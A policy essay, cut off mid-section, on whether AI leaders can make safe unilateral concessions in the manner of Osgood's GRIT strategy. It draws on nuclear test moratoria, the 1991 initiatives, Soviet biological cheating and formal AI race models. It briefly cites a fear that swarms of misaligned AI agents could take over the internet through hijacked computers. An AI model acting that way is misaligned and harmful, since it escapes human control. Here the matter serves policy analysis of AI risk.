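# Whether fast AI races leave room for safe unilateral concessions

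## Osgood's strategy and the objection from AI

Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction, or GRIT, is a strategy for winding down an arms race without first negotiating a treaty. The American psychologist Charles Osgood set it out in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. One side announces a small step of restraint, takes it unilaterally and invites the rival to take some step in return. If the rival does, the first side takes a larger step. Osgood had the United States and the Soviet Union in mind, and the best-known episode resembling his strategy is President Kennedy's suspension of atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963.

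AI companies and governments now face a similar choice. Suppose the leader in AI capability slows its work on stronger models, or opens that work to inspection, before anyone else has agreed to do so. The follower might ease off in turn and begin to reverse the race, or it might use the time to overtake the leader.

A modest version of the experiment began in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same (Huamani and Chan, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower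 pace of development within nine hours on a single Saturday.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours moving first on this kind of step but not on a pause in development. On December 6 he wrote that the US industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026) quotes him as calling the chance that China would join "very low" and saying "but we should try". Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, adds that the pause would have to be verifiable.

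### How GRIT works

Osgood saw an arms race as a loop in which each threat provokes another, and proposed reversing it so that each concession would prompt another. *Unilateral Initiatives*, a 1965 essay by the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz, opens with a passage from the political scientist Mulford Sibley that explains the underlying idea. Each side had built weapons by its own decision, in response to the other and without any agreement, and the open question was whether separate decisions could work as well for reducing arms.

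A round of GRIT goes like this:

1. The initiator announces a specific step and a date, and presents the step as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension.
2. It carries out the step on that date, whatever the rival has done in the meantime.
3. It chooses a step that the rival can verify.
4. It invites a reply without demanding one, and leaves the form of the reply to the rival.
5. If the rival replies, the initiator makes the next step larger. If not, it goes on with small ones.
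6. If the rival exploits the step, the initiator answers in kind, with a measure about large enough to cancel the gain, and then goes back to small steps.

The fourth point separates GRIT from bargaining. In a negotiation, each side can wait for the other to concede first, and Osgood wanted to end that waiting. Horowitz counted an initiative as genuine only if no demand for a matching action comes before or after it. It also has to be small enough that the other side can reply with one of similar size. Such an initiative is far from unilateral disarmament, which Horowitz defined as the total and rapid dismantling of a military establishment, or at least of its nuclear arsenal, whatever the opponent does.

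Osgood set ground rules for GRIT. The most important one for what follows is that no step may reduce the initiator's capacity to retaliate. Whatever the United States gave up, it had to keep enough nuclear force to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker.

Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quoted six of the other rules. The initiator should match the risk of each step to the rival's replies so far. It should spread its steps over different places and over scientific, economic and political fields as well as military ones. The rival should not be able to predict a step before it is announced, so that it has less time to prepare to exploit it. The announcement must be public and include the invitation to reply. The intent must be sincere, since Osgood expected both allies and enemies to see through a sham. And the initiator must persist for a considerable time, even if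 the rival does not reply or tension rises elsewhere.

Persistence and graduation are compatible because the rival's behaviour determines how large the steps become but has much less effect on whether they continue. This limits what a rival can gain by cheating. If each unanswered step reduces the initiator's surplus over its floor by *c*, then *n* steps reduce it by *nc*, and the policy is safe as long as *nc* stays below the initial surplus. An initiator with a large surplus can therefore take small steps for a long time without an answer and remain secure.

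The nonproliferation researcher Sarah Bidgood notes that the ten criteria in an article Osgood published in 1980 put much more emphasis than his earlier work on protecting the initiator if the other side defects. She also cites a caveat from the scholar Nicholas Wheeler that a rival that has behaved well over small things has not shown that it will behave well over large ones, and that the temptation to cheat grows with each round because the stakes do. GRIT itself has no mechanism for dealing with this.

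### The objection

Cold War critics mostly doubted that GRIT would get a response. Horowitz, who had some sympathy for the idea, thought its advocates relied on the American and Soviet systems growing more alike, expected too much reason from officials under stress, and forgot the factory workers whose jobs depended on military production. These doubts carry over to AI with little change. The objection that is special to AI goes further, because it would hold even against a rival who might eventually have answered. It has three parts:

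1. GRIT steps are safe only where the initiator holds military power in surplus.
2. In AI, a small lead may grow into a decisive one.
3. So any step large enough to matter is unsafe.

Premise (1) is a more general form of Osgood's own retaliation rule. Premise (2) is that AI has nothing like the floor that the rule protects. If two hundred surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack (an illustrative figure), a country with a thousand can scrap fifty and be no less safe, even if its rival scraps none. Giving up a month's lead in AI might not be safe in the same way. AI systems already help to build their successors, and Amodei attributes the much faster progress since about the summer of 2026 primarily to this. A side that gets ahead could then pull further ahead, so the harm from an unanswered step would keep growing beyond *c* after the step was over. In the extreme case, the winner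 gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its preferred outcomes on all rivals and keep that position.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. It also assumes that a step can matter to the rival only by using up the initiator's lead. This assumption is plausible for a pause but much less plausible for a published safety test.

The word "may" in premise (2) also leaves a lot open. A small chance of losing everything can justify refusing a step, but only if refusing is safer. Horowitz reported that believers in unilateral disarmament granted its military risks but replied that a continued build-up carried more and larger ones. The same reply can be made about AI. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents (agents pursuing ends their developers did not intend) could be capable of taking over the entire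 internet with a network of hijacked computers. If he is roughly right, the leader is running a serious risk at full speed too, so "unsafe" in (3) has to mean less safe than carrying on.

A surplus may also exist in AI. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Avi Parrack (2026) argues that the real American advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than models that are a few months ahead. On that view, the United States could give up some of its lead time and keep its advantage in computing power.

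People who take the danger of losing to China seriously still disagree about what to do first. In a pair of scenarios for 2028, Anthropic starts with securing the lead through tighter export controls and a defended advantage in computing power, after which it thinks successful engagement with China on safety is most likely. Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues for nearly the reverse in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. It would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. As in GRIT, the United States would move first, but Lifland's plan isn't graduated because it opens with the largest step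 available. Osgood would have started with a much smaller step and based the size of later ones on the other side's responses.

The next section tests premise (1) against the nuclear record, including cases where a rival exploited restraint. The two sections after it cover premise (2), first through formal models of races and then by examining whether a lead in AI would be decisive. The later sections address the questions on which the inference to (3) depends: how long a leader can slow down before the follower overtakes it, what one company's restraint achieves, which concessions cost little capability, whether a rival would believe them, and whether a response could arrive in time.

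### Who concedes, and what

States and companies both invoke the objection, but they stand to lose different things. House Speaker Mike Johnson made the case for states in September 2026, when he said the US could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its competitive edge to China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, reported his remark. It also cited Chinese experts who saw the American calls for a slowdown as one more attempt to contain China, so a rival can evidently see a concession as a manoeuvre.

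Fortune (2026) reported experts' view that no single company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. Anthropic had said something similar in a June 2026 post. The company wrote that one lab could pause immediately, but "it would change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Dawn) without creating the wider deliberation that was missing.

That is a weaker complaint than Johnson's. When one American company drops back and another takes its place, the first loses customers and influence, but the country's lead may hardly change. A government can also bind all the companies in its country to the same rule, and nobody can do this for the United States and China. Anthropic is trying to use that route. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei's follow-up essay, proposes principles for legislation and describes voluntary actions the company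 has taken towards them. Unlike a company, a nuclear-armed state that falls behind in AI still has its warheads, so Osgood's retaliation rule applies to it literally, unless advanced AI would let a rival neutralise those forces.

The kind of step makes at least as much difference as the actor.

| Kind of step | Example | What the initiator loses if no answer comes |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Halting the training of stronger models | Its lead, as fast as the follower can advance |
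| Slowing | Limiting how fast AI may improve its own successors | Part of its lead |
| Disclosing | Admitting outside evaluators; publishing safety policies | Staff time, and any secrets that leak |
| Sharing | Giving rivals methods for keeping models under control | Little, unless the methods also make models more capable |
| Promising about use | Forswearing AI help with biological weapons | The forsworn use |

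The objection is strongest against stopping AI development. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland quotes this claim in order to dispute it.

Slowing down is harder to classify as safe or unsafe. Amodei has argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage", and compared such a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each country its deterrent. But Huamani and Chan report this as part of a proposed agreement among governments, in which the rival slows down too, so it does not show that a leader could safely slow down alone. The comparison also assumes that AI has some equivalent of a deterrent that survives the cap, and premise (2) gives reason to doubt that.

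Disclosure gives up much less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists the main demands of American safety proposals, including publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers, and testing whether a model can hack critical infrastructure, and calls them "relatively cheap asks". Altman says that heavier measures, such as monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), "have significant costs". Disclosure can also reveal too little. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that until companies make their commitments firm and public, independent auditing remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled", which falls short of Osgood's requirement that the rival be able to verify the step.

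Premise (2) raises an indirect problem for sharing. A technique that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful. If it does, sharing it speeds up diffusion, the progress that a follower makes by learning from the leader's published, copied or stolen work.

A promise not to use AI in certain ways does not slow research. Amodei ranks a ban on "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses" as the most feasible agreement between governments, ahead of joint testing before release and well ahead of any limit on the speed of development. A state could make the same promise alone and give up almost no capability. But a state that meant to break the promise could make it just as easily, so the promise by itself is a poor costly signal, meaning an action that reveals a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would not find it worthwhile.

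## Why nuclear cuts cost little, and when restraint was exploited

Overkill is the usual term for nuclear weapons beyond what a country needs for deterrence. A country has overkill only if it has a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. A country whose missiles an enemy could destroy in their silos has no overkill, however many it owns. But once the surviving forces could ruin the attacker, more warheads would add to the damage but hardly change the attacker's decision about whether to attack.

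### The Pentagon's arithmetic

Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, turned this idea into a planning rule called assured destruction. McNamara (1967) defined it in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech as a highly reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor, even after absorbing a surprise first strike. The threshold for unacceptable damage was a matter of judgement. He told President Johnson in December 1964, in the US Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, that killing about a quarter of the Soviet population and destroying more than two-thirds of Soviet industry should be enough. Two of his analysts, Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, later gave the standard as 20 to 25 percent of the population and half of industry, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on their book.

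The 1964 memo also has a table of the damage that different numbers of warheads would do. It counts only warheads that reach Soviet cities and explode there, each with a yield of one megaton, and it assumes that the Soviet Union has few fallout shelters.

| Delivered warheads | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population killed | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 11% | 50% |
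| 200 | 46 | 19% | 65% |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 74% |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,200 | 109 | 45% | 79% |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 80% |

Deaths rise by roughly 23 million each time the number of delivered warheads doubles. If *N* is that number, the formula 25 + 23 log₂(*N*/100) gives the deaths in millions to within three million of every row. Its slope is about 33/*N* million deaths per warhead, so the 100th warhead kills about 330,000 people and the 1,600th about 21,000. McNamara explained that an attacker uses up the big cities first and, beyond about 850 warheads, is hitting towns of fewer than 20,000 people. Industrial targets run out sooner, because the 100 largest Soviet cities held 64 percent of industry but only 24 percent of the population. Leitenberg (2026) points out more generally that cities cannot move and their number is roughly constant, so the calculation has a natural stopping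 point.

The last doubling, from 800 to 1,600 warheads, destroys another three percentage points of industry and kills 24 million more people. That is an enormous number of deaths, but it adds little to deterrence once the threshold has been passed, because a Soviet leader willing to accept 94 million deaths would probably accept 118 million too. A country able to deliver 1,600 warheads could therefore cut to 800, then to 400, and still meet McNamara's 1964 standard. Cutting to 200 would leave it just short of the standard for both deaths and industrial destruction.

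A country has to own more warheads than it needs to deliver. McNamara's planners considered what share of the force would be on alert, what share of that would survive a first strike, what share of the survivors would work, and what share of those would get through the enemy's defences. If each share were 80 percent (an illustrative figure), 41 percent of the force would arrive, and delivering 400 warheads would take almost 1,000. In 1967 the United States had many more than that, with over 2,200 weapons on its alert forces alone, averaging more than a megaton each.

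The Soviet Union could shrink this surplus through its own programmes. McNamara calculated that 540 Minuteman missiles were enough to attack about 150 Soviet cities. If the Soviet Union defended 15 cities against missiles and aimed 300 of its own at the Minuteman silos, the number needed rose to 950.

The assured destruction standard was partly an argument in a budget fight. William Kaufmann, one of McNamara's aides, later called it a "white lie" and a device "to try to fend off the Air Force", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001) recounts. Air Force commanders wanted to destroy Soviet forces before the Soviets could use them, a strategy called counterforce, and had asked for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles. Under counterforce, the list of targets grows with the enemy's arsenal, so the number of weapons needed has no obvious ceiling. Whether an arsenal contains overkill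 therefore depends on its goal, and much of the later argument about cuts has been about what that goal should be.

### Steps that the rival answered

On June 10, 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy said in a speech at American University that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". According to Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, the Soviet authorities printed the speech in full in Pravda and Izvestia and stopped jamming the Voice of America so that their citizens could hear it. They also paused their testing without announcing it. Within about ten days, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline.

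The larger reply came in July, when Khrushchev dropped his insistence on a comprehensive test ban and accepted one that covered only the atmosphere. Kimball explains in *JFK's American University Speech Echoes Through Time* that this broke a long deadlock because a ban on atmospheric tests needed no on-site inspections, which the two sides had argued about for years. Negotiators in Moscow finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty on July 25, after twelve days. The next day, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Khrushchev told the American negotiator that Kennedy's speech was the best by any president since Roosevelt. The Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19 in September.

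Both sides then announced lower military spending, small troop withdrawals from Central Europe and cuts in the production of fissile material for weapons. They discussed each step informally beforehand but did not negotiate the details or verify the results. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example". By the autumn the exchange was slowing, partly because West Germany and other allies had become uneasy about it.

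The episode fits GRIT closely, though it is less certain that Kennedy got the idea from Osgood. Bunn writes that Kennedy drew on GRIT. The documentary evidence Bidgood cites is a White House record showing that someone in Ann Arbor sent in a copy of Osgood's book. The warm Soviet response also has other possible explanations. The missile crisis had frightened both leaders, Kennedy's staff had sounded out Moscow before the speech, and both countries had just finished large series of atmospheric tests.

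The United States lost very little by its pledge, partly because the pledge restrained it so little. It went on testing underground, and according to Pentagon thinking reported in Time's *Defense*, improving a missile's accuracy by 20 percent was worth as much as doubling its warhead's yield and required no nuclear tests. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara estimated that the Soviet Union had 310 to 364 intercontinental missile launchers in 1966 and would have 660 to 1,000 by 1971, while the United States planned to stay just above 1,000. The Soviet Union had overtaken the United States by 1970. Even this much larger Soviet gain did not push the United States below the floor, because it could still destroy Soviet society after a first strike.

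The second success was far bigger. On September 27, 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced the first of the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. The United States would eliminate its ground-launched tactical weapons (short-range arms such as nuclear artillery shells), remove tactical weapons from its ships, and take its strategic bombers off alert. Bush committed to these steps whatever Moscow did, and called on it to take comparable ones. On October 5, Gorbachev responded by promising to destroy nuclear artillery shells, mines and short-range missile warheads, remove tactical weapons from ships, and stand down his own bombers. In January 1992 Bush announced a second round, which ended or cut back several missile and bomber programmes, and President Yeltsin replied the next day by stopping production of two types of bomber and of long-range cruise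 missiles.

American tactical warheads fell from about 8,000 to 1,600, according to Matthew Costlow in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Journal of Policy & Strategy* (2025). The whole US stockpile halved between 1990 and 1994, which Koch describes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (2018) as the largest reduction in any period that short.

Moscow had its own reasons to agree. Sokov and Potter describe its reaction as immediate and positive, and say its main concern was keeping control of tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus as the Soviet Union broke up. American officials worried about the same thing. So 1991 is good evidence that unilateral steps can be much faster than a treaty when both sides already want the result, but weaker evidence about how a rival that would rather keep its weapons would respond.

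The initiatives had no verification system, and a dispute over compliance followed. The US government had estimated the Soviet tactical arsenal at 17,000 warheads and expected the Soviet Union to destroy about 10,000 and store 2,000. Within a few years, American officials publicly doubted that Russia was keeping its promises. They have since accused it of keeping ground-launched weapons it had pledged to eliminate, while Russia maintains that it met its commitments. Recent US estimates put Russia's tactical arsenal at 1,000 to 2,000 warheads, several times the American number.

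Costlow thinks the United States also lost flexibility. It kept only aircraft-delivered bombs in Europe and withdrew all its nuclear weapons from South Korea. Congress also cut the weapons factories and laboratories, and by 1992 the official in charge of them was warning that the country might be "teetering on the brink of losing our nuclear competence". A new nuclear-armed cruise missile for the navy is not due until 2034. Costlow says the initiatives were only one cause of this decline, and the cruise missile is a poor example of the harm they did. Bush's initiative took the old missile off ships but left it in storage. Sokov and Potter note that Washington decided to retire it only in 2010, so the United States could have returned it to ships for almost twenty years.

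### Steps that the rival ignored or exploited

Kennedy's pledge came less than two years after an earlier pause in nuclear testing had collapsed. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop. The United States and Britain finished a series of their own and stopped at the end of October. After two last Soviet explosions in early November, none of the three tested for almost three years, though no treaty bound them. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume, but would give notice first. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

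On August 30, 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so two days later. It had clearly been preparing for months. By the end of the year it had set off more than fifty explosions, including the largest ever, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks, but it had let its preparations for atmospheric testing lapse and did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

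In this case the United States lost perhaps eight months in one kind of testing, and the Soviets gained whatever they learned in the meantime. That mattered less than it seemed to at the time. McNamara later told senators that very high-yield warheads were relatively poor weapons for retaliation, because the huge missiles that carry them are hard to hide, harden or move. Kennedy said in 1962 that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. His pledge the following year kept to the spirit of that statement, since other countries could detect a Soviet atmospheric test from outside Soviet territory.

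Gorbachev's experience was different. Nobody cheated, but the United States never joined his halt on nuclear tests. He stopped Soviet tests on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, arguing that the Soviets had hurried through a series of tests just beforehand and that the United States needed more tests to keep its weapons reliable and to develop new ones. Gorbachev extended the halt several times and let American scientists set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. The United States carried out more than twenty tests during the halt, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

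For about eighteen months, the Soviet Union gave up test data while the United States went on collecting it. The Soviet Union still had tens of thousands of warheads, and no American test in that period threatened its ability to retaliate. The moratorium may have failed as much because of what Gorbachev requested as because of his rival. He asked for one particular reply, which the Reagan administration thought would require a large sacrifice, whereas Osgood wanted the rival to choose its own. But Kennedy's pledge also depended on one particular kind of restraint, and it worked, so the size of the sacrifice probably mattered more than the wording of the request. When Gorbachev announced another moratorium in October 1991, Congress halted American tests within a year.

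The worst case of exploited restraint involved biological weapons. On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced them and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile, without waiting for any other country. The Soviet Union appeared to reciprocate by signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but the treaty had no provision for inspections. Soon afterwards, the Soviets began to greatly expand their secret weapons programme under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax from a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed more than sixty people, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Another defector, Ken Alibek, recalled that he and his colleagues had never believed that the Americans had stopped.

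Nixon gave up biological weapons, which his advisers thought slow and unreliable, and also unnecessary because the United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. That judgement held up, in that the Soviet programme never gave Moscow a way to disarm the United States. But for most of two decades, the United States planned its vaccines and defences without knowing what it might have to defend against. If biological weapons had been the only thing deterring a Soviet attack, Nixon's decision could have been disastrous, and the United States would have found out too late.

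### The case that superiority mattered

All these assessments judge what the initiator lost by McNamara's standard, the ability to retaliate. Some strategists think this is the wrong standard, and the political scientist Matthew Kroenig made their case at length in a 2018 book. He treats a nuclear crisis as a contest over who will accept more risk. If a state would gain *B* by holding firm and suffer *C* in a nuclear war, it should hold firm as long as the probability of war is below *B*/*C*. A state with superior forces can destroy some of the enemy's weapons before they launch, so its *C* is lower and it can accept a higher probability of war. Its rival knows this and backs down first.

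McNamara's figures give some idea of how much superiority could help. In his later draft memorandum, he estimated that a combined Soviet attack on American cities and forces in 1971 would kill 30 to 45 percent of Americans, compared with 28 percent if the United States struck first. By Kroenig's logic, reducing deaths from 45 to 28 percent should let a president run about 1.6 times as much risk. It is unclear whether any president would reason this way when 28 percent means nearly 60 million deaths. McNamara also thought that the Soviets could offset American efforts to protect most of the population for substantially less than those efforts would cost.

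Other members of this school doubt that a second strike is ever permanently secure. Brendan Green and Austin Long argue that retaliatory forces are more vulnerable than most theorists assume. If so, some of the weapons that looked excessive were protection in case an enemy learned to find submarines or mobile missiles. In 2023 a bipartisan congressional commission concluded that the United States needed a nuclear force that was larger, different in composition, or both, to face both Russia and China.

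Preble and Ruiz (2026) make the opposing case in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*. They argue that nuclear weapons are suited to deterring an attack, and that superiority theorists wrongly credit them with the power to compel a rival to do something. They examine four crises that those theorists often cite, including Cuba in 1962 and the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, and conclude that the leaders involved found superiority irrelevant at best and a source of dangerous pressure at worst. The United States had far more warheads than the Soviet Union during the Cuban crisis, yet Kennedy made a concession of his own by secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey. Preble and Ruiz also argue that once a country has enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack, adding more signals offensive intent and prompts its rival to build more.

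A handful of crises can't settle this, and each side has its own interpretation of all of them. But the two arguments overlap less than they seem to. Preble and Ruiz limit theirs to deterring a nuclear attack on one's own country, and grant that a threat of nuclear war on behalf of an ally is much harder to make credible. Costlow's objection to the 1991 cuts is almost entirely about allies. So it is quite possible that the cuts left the United States as well protected as before but made South Korea or Poland less confident of American protection. The dissenters have shown that overkill could be useful, but not that any of the steps described here left the initiator open to attack.

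### Four conditions for a safe step

The nuclear record suggests that a step is safe when the initiator has a surplus, when the balance changes slowly, when the rival's forces are visible, and when the initiator can reverse the step. These conditions work together. Suppose that the rival exploits a step and gains on the initiator at a rate *g*. The initiator takes a time *d* to notice and a further time *r* to undo the step. It stays secure if

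*g* × (*d* + *r*) < *S*,

where *S* is its surplus over the floor. Dividing by *g* gives *S*/*g*, which is the response window, the time a side has to detect and answer a rival's secret advance before it loses its position.

In 1961 *d* was only days, since nobody can hide a large atmospheric explosion, and *r* was about eight months. In the biological case *d* was close to two decades, but the United States remained secure because *g* was practically zero. No quantity of anthrax could sink an American missile submarine. Nuclear build-ups fell between these two cases. McNamara thought he might see a new Soviet multiple-warhead programme only about three years before the Soviets deployed it in strength. His estimates could also be wrong, and at one point he raised his forecast of Soviet missile launchers for 1968 from between 514 and 582 to between 600 and 700. The American surplus was large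 enough to make an error of that size harmless.

| Condition | In the nuclear record | Question for a step in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus | Over 2,200 alert weapons in 1967, with 400 needed on target | If the rival took full advantage, would the initiator still be secure? |
| Slow change | Around three years' warning of a major new missile programme | How far could the rival get in each month without an answer? |
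| Visible forces | Silos and atmospheric tests easy to see, biological laboratories easy to hide | Would the initiator know that the rival was pulling ahead? |
| Reversibility | Eight months to resume atmospheric tests, and decades to rebuild some tactical forces | How soon could the initiator be back at full speed, with its staff and computing power intact? |

The inequality also shows that premise (1) is too simple. A step requires some surplus, but the amount depends on the other three conditions, and an initiator that can notice exploitation and reverse the step quickly may need very little. Nuclear powers seldom had to react quickly because their surplus was so large. An AI developer with a lead of a few months would have to, especially if *g* grew during the delay because AI was speeding up its own development.

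## What race models say about holding back

In the inequality *g* × (*d* + *r*) < *S*, the rival's rate of gain, *g*, is fixed. In a real race, the rival chooses how hard to push based on what it expects the other side to do. Game theorists have built models of AI races to study such choices. These models are too simple to forecast what the United States or China will do, but they can show which facts the objection to unilateral restraint depends on.

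### How much safety a lead can buy

Most later work builds on a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

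A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is called enmity. When enmity is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, so the race is winner-take-all.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking would then be worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, because that is the probability that its AI would work. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. So the follower stays behind as long as

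(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. The table gives the resulting risk of disaster for three sizes of lead.

| Enmity | Value of losing safely, relative to winning | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (winner-take-all) | None | 90% | 80% | 60% |
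| 0.5 | Half | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.25 | Three quarters | 60% | 20% | 0% |

In the winner-take-all race, a leader with a lead of 0.2 accepts an 80 percent risk of disaster, because it regards losing as just as bad as disaster. With an enmity of 0.25, a leader with a lead of 0.4 can take every precaution and still have 0.15 of its lead to spare. The leader could give up this spare lead, the closest thing in the model to nuclear overkill, without tempting the follower to overtake.

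In the model from *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), firms can also reduce enmity if they all pledge to donate a share of any enormous profits from AI. If firms value the donations as highly as their own profits, pledging three quarters of the prize cuts the effective enmity in a winner-take-all race from 1 to 0.25. A leader with a lead of 0.2 can then raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.8. If firms value the donations 40 percent less than their own profits, the leader can still raise its safety to 0.56.

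Bova and colleagues have the pledge take effect only once every firm has signed, but the same arithmetic works for a leader acting alone. Suppose the leader promises the follower a share τ of a winner-take-all prize and gets no promise in return. Staying behind is now worth τ*s* to the follower, which gives it less reason to hurry, so the leader can raise its safety level to Δ/(1 − τ). The leader keeps only 1 − τ of the prize if it wins, so its expected payoff is still Δ. With a lead of 0.2, promising away three quarters of the prize would cut the risk of disaster from 80 to 20 percent without lowering the leader's expected payoff. This works only if the follower believes the promise.

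### Why knowing a rival's position can add risk

Armstrong and colleagues compare races that differ in what teams know about capabilities. For two teams in a winner-take-all race, with capabilities that could fall anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give a risk of disaster of zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if every team knows all capabilities.

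Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, take every precaution here because a small cut in safety would probably not change who wins. But once everyone can see that two teams are close, both know that a small cut could decide the race. Seeing a wide gap would reassure the leader, but it could not make the race safer than it was when teams knew nothing and took every precaution. But when enmity is low and capability counts for little compared with risk-taking, making all capabilities public can be safer than having each team know only its own.

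This complicates the case for disclosure as a low-risk first step. In the model, the danger comes from revealing capability, whereas Osgood wanted the rival to see the initiator's restraint. An outside evaluator who confirms that a company is following its safety rules reveals something about *s*, while one who reports how strong its next AI system is reveals *c*. Many evaluations would reveal both. A leader that is far ahead has little to fear from revealing its capabilities, but one that is only just ahead might prefer inspections that check its precautions and keep its capabilities confidential.

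### How near the finish is

Armstrong and colleagues' race ends after a single choice, whereas the race in Han, Pereira and colleagues' *To regulate or not* (2019) lasts many rounds. In each round, a safe player pays a small cost and advances one step, while an unsafe player pays nothing and advances further, by 1.5 steps in the main example. Each round also brings in some revenue, and whoever finishes first wins a much larger prize. An unsafe player may suffer a setback that wipes out its winnings, with probability *p* if it is always unsafe and proportionally lower probability if it is unsafe only some of the time.

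The researchers simulated a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing better, rather than assuming that players reason perfectly. Some players always act safely, some always act unsafely, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

The outcome depends heavily on how long the race lasts. In the paper's example, the prize is 10,000 and the revenue is 4 per round. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, and speed matters far more than revenue. If it takes a million rounds, the prize is worth 0.01 per round, and safe strategies mostly take over unless setbacks and the detection of unsafe work are both unlikely.

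In a short race, the result depends on *p*, the probability that an unsafe player loses its winnings. Two unsafe players finish 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so both are better off safe if (1 − *p*) × 1.5 < 1, or *p* is above 33 percent. Safe behaviour spreads only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78 percent, because an unsafe player also takes the whole prize from every safe rival it meets. Between 33 and 78 percent, everyone would gain from safety, but the population still becomes unsafe.

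The strategy closest here to GRIT is to start safe and then copy the rival. In a short race, this does no better against unsafe rivals than always playing safe, because the unsafe rival gains half a step in the first round and matching its speed afterwards never closes the gap. This supports the objection, since a single unanswered concession loses the entire prize. But Han and colleagues' players start level. A leader that began a full step ahead could make the same opening concession, start copying the rival in the second round and still finish first.

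### Four possible worlds

In May 2026 a group of mostly philosophers published a model that is closer to the choice facing governments. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider two states that could each develop superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all economically relevant work. Each state either races or pauses. The result depends on five quantities:

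- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, so *W* plays the same role as enmity.
- The cost of lost control, *C*, falls on both states. A disaster gives each of them −*C*, and *C* can be greater than 1.
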